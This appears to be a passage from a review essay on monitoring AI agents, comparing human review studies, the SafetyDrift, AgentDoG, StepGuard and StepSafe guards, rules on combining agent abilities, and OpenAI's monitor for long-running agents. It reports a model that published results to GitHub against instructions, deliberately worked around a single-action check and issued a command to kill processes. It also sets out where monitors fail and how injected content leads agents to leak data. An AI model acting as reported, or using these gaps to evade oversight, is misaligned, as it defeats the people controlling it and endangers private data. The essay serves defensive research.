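One response to vague plans is to make the agent state its assumptions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested this with people who were checking an agent's finished work. In the first of three user studies, participants read a detailed list of the agent's steps and missed small but important errors. The researchers then tried several other designs and found that showing the steps gave useful context but could also encourage people to rely on the agent too much. Their final interface stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using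 it found errors faster and felt more confident, but they weren't meaningfully more accurate.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) also found that confidence is a poor guide. The study tracked where 36 people looked and what they did during programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct work, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a defect that nothing drew attention to. Participants were often highly confident while missing these silent defects. Some ran generic checks that couldn't have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it and misread it. A harmful combination of steps is likely to be silent in the same way, since each step seems to succeed.

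*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) concludes that people should take part in decisions as the agent makes them, and that better review after the fact isn't enough. The researchers built a spreadsheet agent whose steps users can inspect and change. In a comparison with an ordinary agent, involving users in decisions affected both the results and how well they understood the task. The comparison had only 16 participants, however, and seeing every decision is demanding for the user, as He and colleagues found.

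These studies mostly measure whether people notice an agent's mistakes. None set out to test whether people reading a plan notice when two steps that are each sound on their own are harmful together. The closest evidence is from the classifier in *PlanGuard*, which did better when it read a household robot's whole plan than when it judged each subtask separately. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) warns that much of the oversight research is conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee agents in real work.

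### SafetyDrift's forecast

Even a careful reader of a plan can't judge what the agent has yet to discover. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people have to assess an agent's actions while it works, because agents are flexible by design and nobody can list every sequence of actions they might take or every way they might fail.

SafetyDrift, the monitor built by Dhodapkar and Pishori, automates part of that assessment. It tracks the data an agent has accessed, the tools it has used and whether its actions can be undone. It forecasts violations from this record, which has only 60 possible states.

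In tests, the monitor caught 94.7% of the violations and wrongly flagged 11.8% of the safe runs. A language model that judged one action at a time caught 52.6% and wrongly flagged 38.2%. Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. The monitor warned 3.7 steps ahead on average and took less than a hundredth of a millisecond per step, compared with 588 milliseconds for the language model.

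The main weakness is that Dhodapkar and Pishori used largely the same rules to label runs as violations and to set the risk levels on which the monitor bases its forecast. The monitor was therefore predicting how its own rules would label a run a few steps later. The language model had to predict those labels using its own criteria for a violation, and its score fell whenever its criteria and the rules gave different results.

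A simpler monitor, which flagged steps that used a network tool, caught only 44.7% of violations. This is puzzling because, under the rules, a run can't become a violation until the agent has used the network, so the monitor should catch nearly all of them. Dhodapkar and Pishori explain that it often flags too late, which suggests that they counted only flags raised before the violating step. If so, a judge that would have refused the leaking email just before the agent sent it got no credit for preventing the leak.

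The record also loses the order of events. Suppose an agent reads customers' emails, looks up a postcode on a public website and then permanently deletes its own temporary file. If the lookup counts as reversible, the rules put the agent at "mild", then "critical", then "violated". The agent has accessed sensitive data, used the network and done something irreversible, but it did these in three separate actions and sent no customer data anywhere. Schneider's monitor with a single bit of memory would have checked only whether the agent sent anything after reading the emails.

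All the tasks were simulations, and nearly all the evidence comes from one agent model, Claude Sonnet. The researchers also ran 19 tasks with the smaller Claude Haiku and found similar violation rates in each type of task, including 100% in communication. They take this as preliminary evidence that the pattern comes from the tasks rather than the model. But the labels depend mainly on which tools and files an agent uses, and any agent that must send a report on sensitive files will use much the same tools and files.

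### Guards that judge an action in context

Other researchers have trained language models to do this work. *AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, presents a model that reads a complete trajectory and says whether it was unsafe, where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm could follow. It defines an unsafe trajectory as follows:

a trajectory is unsafe ⇔ at least one of its steps is unsafe

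This makes the composition claim true by definition, because a trajectory must then be safe if all its steps are safe. SafetyDrift defines the case this rules out, in which each step is safe in context but the steps together violate a requirement.

The two definitions often lead to the same verdict. In the customer-feedback case, a reviewer who has read the whole trajectory can judge that sending the raw records was an unsafe step, which makes the trajectory unsafe under AgentDoG's definition. Even SafetyDrift's twelve rules mark the step at which a run becomes a violation.

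The definitions can give different verdicts when nobody can fault any particular step, even with the full trajectory in view. If an agent deletes one slow test after another until hardly any remain, an overseer using SafetyDrift's definition could call the series a violation without blaming any particular deletion. A reviewer using AgentDoG's would have to pick a deletion to blame, perhaps arbitrarily, or call the trajectory safe. The verdicts can also differ for the scheduling assistant whose choice of meeting time depended on a secret, since every time it offered was allowed. If the company had required at least 50 tests to remain, both definitions would give the same verdict on the deletions, because the one that left 49 would be the unsafe step.

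The definition also shaped the training data. The developers created more than 100,000 artificial trajectories, planning each one around an exact point where the risk appears and then making the agent either handle it or fail. A model trained this way has little chance to learn about harm with no such point. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), which describes the model's successor, keeps the same definition. On a test of 1,000 trajectories, about half of them unsafe, the best version classified 78.4% correctly, compared with 73.7% for GPT-5.4. When the developers used the new model to guard a working agent, it reviewed the trajectory just before the agent delivered its final response, and the agent could already have sent an email by then.

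*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to check each action before the agent takes it. The model receives the user's request, the available tools, all the earlier steps and the proposed action. The training data groups trajectories in fours to teach the model to judge the action and not just the tool. In the first, the agent takes an unsafe action. The next two are identical until that action, but the agent refuses in one and finds a safe way to continue in the other. The fourth uses the same tools for a harmless task. A guard that treated every email sent after reading private data as a leak, as SafetyDrift's rules do, would do badly on these groups.

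StepGuard's average accuracy was 84.8% on two tests of single actions, compared with 81.3% for GPT-5.4. AgentDoG scored 52.5% on these tests, although it averaged 74.1% on complete trajectories. Accuracy alone can mislead because most actions in one of the tests were safe. A content filter called Qwen3-Guard scored about 71% on that test while flagging almost none of the unsafe actions. StepGuard did well on both safe and unsafe actions.

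Zheng and colleagues also let StepGuard supervise a working agent that faced hostile instructions. The attacks succeeded 77.3% less often than with no guard, which would bring a success rate of 20% down to about 4.5%, and the agent's performance on its ordinary tasks fell by only 2.8 points. The researchers discarded any scenario from their planning program that did not contain exactly one unsafe action to build the trajectories around. StepGuard can therefore use the history to recognise a bad step, but it has not been trained on accidental combinations of steps that are harmful together when no single step is bad.

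In *STEPSAFE*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) considered when a guard should intervene. Their model can allow an action, pause to ask the user a question, or stop. For each unsafe trajectory in the training data, they marked the step at which the risk first becomes visible, the step that breaks the policy, and the last step at which someone could still prevent the harm. Suppose an agent attaches a file of raw customer records to a draft, schedules the email for five o'clock and carries on with other work. The risk becomes visible when the agent attaches the file, the agent breaks the policy when it schedules the email, and an overseer can still prevent the harm until just before five.

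The training rewards each decision according to where it falls:

| Stage | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No visible risk yet | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Risk visible, policy not yet broken | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| The step that breaks the policy, if the harm is still preventable later | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Between that step and the last chance | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| The last chance to prevent the harm | −1 | −1 | +1 |

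This gives the guard a reason not to object too early. SafetyDrift has that problem, and would probably have stopped the customer-feedback agent from reading the feedback at all. Gu and colleagues describe a similar mistake, in which a guard that objects as soon as it sees personal data would block a report the user was entitled to. The last row is harder to justify. When an agent is about to send an email, the guard has its last chance to intervene, but it can also hold the email back by asking the user, "Should this include the customers' phone numbers?" The user might approve it carelessly, but a flat refusal could stop an email that only needed editing.

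Across five benchmarks, StepSafe scored 53.0 on Youden's J, the share of unsafe cases caught minus the share of safe cases wrongly flagged, and its best rival scored 46.2. For example, a guard that caught 70% of unsafe cases and wrongly flagged 17% of safe ones would score 53. SafetyDrift's monitor scored about 83 by the same measure on its own test, but simply flagging every communication and data-handling run would score about 85 on the full set of runs. Scores from different tests are very weak evidence of which guard is better.

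StepSafe also sees only a limited part of the earlier history, so it may miss a harm whose parts lie far apart.

### Forbidding combinations of abilities

Developers can avoid judging sequences of steps by deciding beforehand which abilities an agent may have at the same time. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warned against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out, because someone who controls the untrusted content could instruct the agent to send them the private data. Withholding any one of the three abilities prevents this attack.

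Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a rule. According to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which reproduces it, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse hostile instructions:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it changes things or communicates with the outside.

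Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security* reports that an agent that needs all three of Meta's properties should work under supervision, such as a person approving its actions. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's. For example, an agent that reads web pages and private files and edits a private calendar has all three of Meta's properties, but it may have no way to send the data to anyone.

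The rule is easy to apply, because a developer only has to check the agent's permissions, and no guard has to recognise the harmful sequence. But it restricts many useful agents. Meta's example is an assistant that reads incoming mail, searches the inbox for context and sends replies. That agent has all three properties, so a person would have to supervise it. The customer-feedback agent has them too, since customers write the emails it reads.

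An agent can cause an accident without having all three abilities. Suppose an agent summarises staff performance reviews for a manager and emails her the result. It reads nothing from outsiders, so it satisfies both rules, but it could still send the reviews to the whole company by choosing the wrong mailing list. Both rules are meant to prevent attacks, so they don't cover an agent that misuses two abilities without being attacked. Forbidding every pair of abilities as well would leave an agent that could read private data but do nothing with it.

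### OpenAI's monitor for long-running agents

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company let some staff use a model that can work alone for very long periods, and that the model did things the company's tests had not anticipated. In one evaluation, it published its results on the public site GitHub despite instructions to post them only to the company's Slack. In another case, it deliberately worked around a check that looked at single actions. OpenAI concluded that each step can look acceptable even when the user would not have approved the outcome, and it suspended access.

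Before restoring limited access, OpenAI added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it develops and looks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well during long runs, and trained the new model to retain them better. An agent that has forgotten a restriction may break it by accident.

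To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and the company judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. It gives no counts or false-alarm rate, and it acknowledges that the model may not repeat its bad behaviour in a replay. The severity judgement is also debatable. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop on that machine, and the command did nothing only because it timed out. An overseer deciding whether to approve such a command has to judge what it could do, since the outcome isn't known yet.

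As of 20 July, OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it had restored access. This is useful evidence from real work, which most of the other monitors lack, but it comes from the company that built the system and covers a limited group of users. The monitor also looks mainly for agents pushing past a limit. In the customer-feedback case, the agent follows its instructions and meets no barrier, so this kind of monitor might not flag anything.

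### False alarms, cost and separate sessions

SafetyDrift's false-alarm rate of 11.8% looks low partly because more than half of its test runs were violations. The monitor raised nine correct alarms for each false one. Suppose instead that one run in a hundred does harm and the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates stay the same. In 10,000 runs, it would catch about 95 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 1,170 of the 9,900 harmless ones, which is roughly twelve false alarms for each correct one. If a person needs two minutes to review each alarm, stopping those 95 harmful runs takes about 42 hours. That time is well spent if each run would have leaked customers' records, but hard to justify if most would have put a meeting in the wrong calendar.

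The time is worth taking only if the person checks carefully. After a dozen false alarms in a row, many people will probably press "continue" on the next one without checking. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* missed defects while feeling sure of their work, even without a history of false alarms to make them careless. OpenAI says its first version was deliberately cautious and that it has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions. Each of these changes risks letting some harmful runs through.

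Monitors that read more of the trajectory also cost more. A monitor that rereads everything before each action reads one step, then two, then three, and so on, which for *n* steps comes to

1 + 2 + ... + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1)/2

If a monitor rereads the whole history at every step, a 30-step run takes 465 readings of a step, and a 2,000-step run takes about two million. Developers can reuse some of the computation, but most designs also shorten the history. StepSafe reads a limited part of it. SafetyDrift keeps only three values, which makes it very fast but also causes it to confuse a deleted temporary file with a leak. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that compresses the trajectory into an internal signal, which steers the agent's own model before it chooses each action, so no separate model has to review the action. The method brought the success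 rate of attacks spread over several requests below 8%. But only a developer with access to the model's internals can use it, and it doesn't produce a verdict that an overseer could inspect.

None of these designs covers harm spread over separate sessions. SafetyDrift starts a new record for each run. Meta's rule applies within a session, so one session might read private records and save notes on them in a shared folder, and another with access to that folder might read web pages and send messages. Each session appears to have only two of the three properties unless somebody notices that the notes contain private data. The two messages that let a client work out which engineer was ill could also have come from separate sessions.

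Some recent tests include agents that keep information between sessions. *AgentDoG 1.5* reports on a benchmark of 500 trajectories from one such agent, OpenClaw, and its risk categories include contaminated memory and confusion over whose session the agent is in. But the reviewer still gives one verdict per trajectory, so it can miss a harm that spans two trajectories unless the later one contains enough evidence of the earlier one.

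Keeping the record forever doesn't work. In SafetyDrift's model, the values for data and tools never fall, and Dhodapkar and Pishori calculate that every agent that keeps running eventually reaches "violated". They point out that real agents finish their tasks and stop. But if the record carried over between tasks, an agent that had once read a password and once used the network would count as a violator the next time it did anything irreversible, even deleting its own temporary file a month later.

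A more practical approach is to keep the record with whatever needs protecting. If every file carries a label, as in Tether, the notes stay private whichever session opens them. In the engineers' case, the company would need to list what its agents have told each client and keep that list for as long as the client might combine the facts. Someone also has to decide in advance which clients and facts to track, much as a court has to decide which steps belong to one act.
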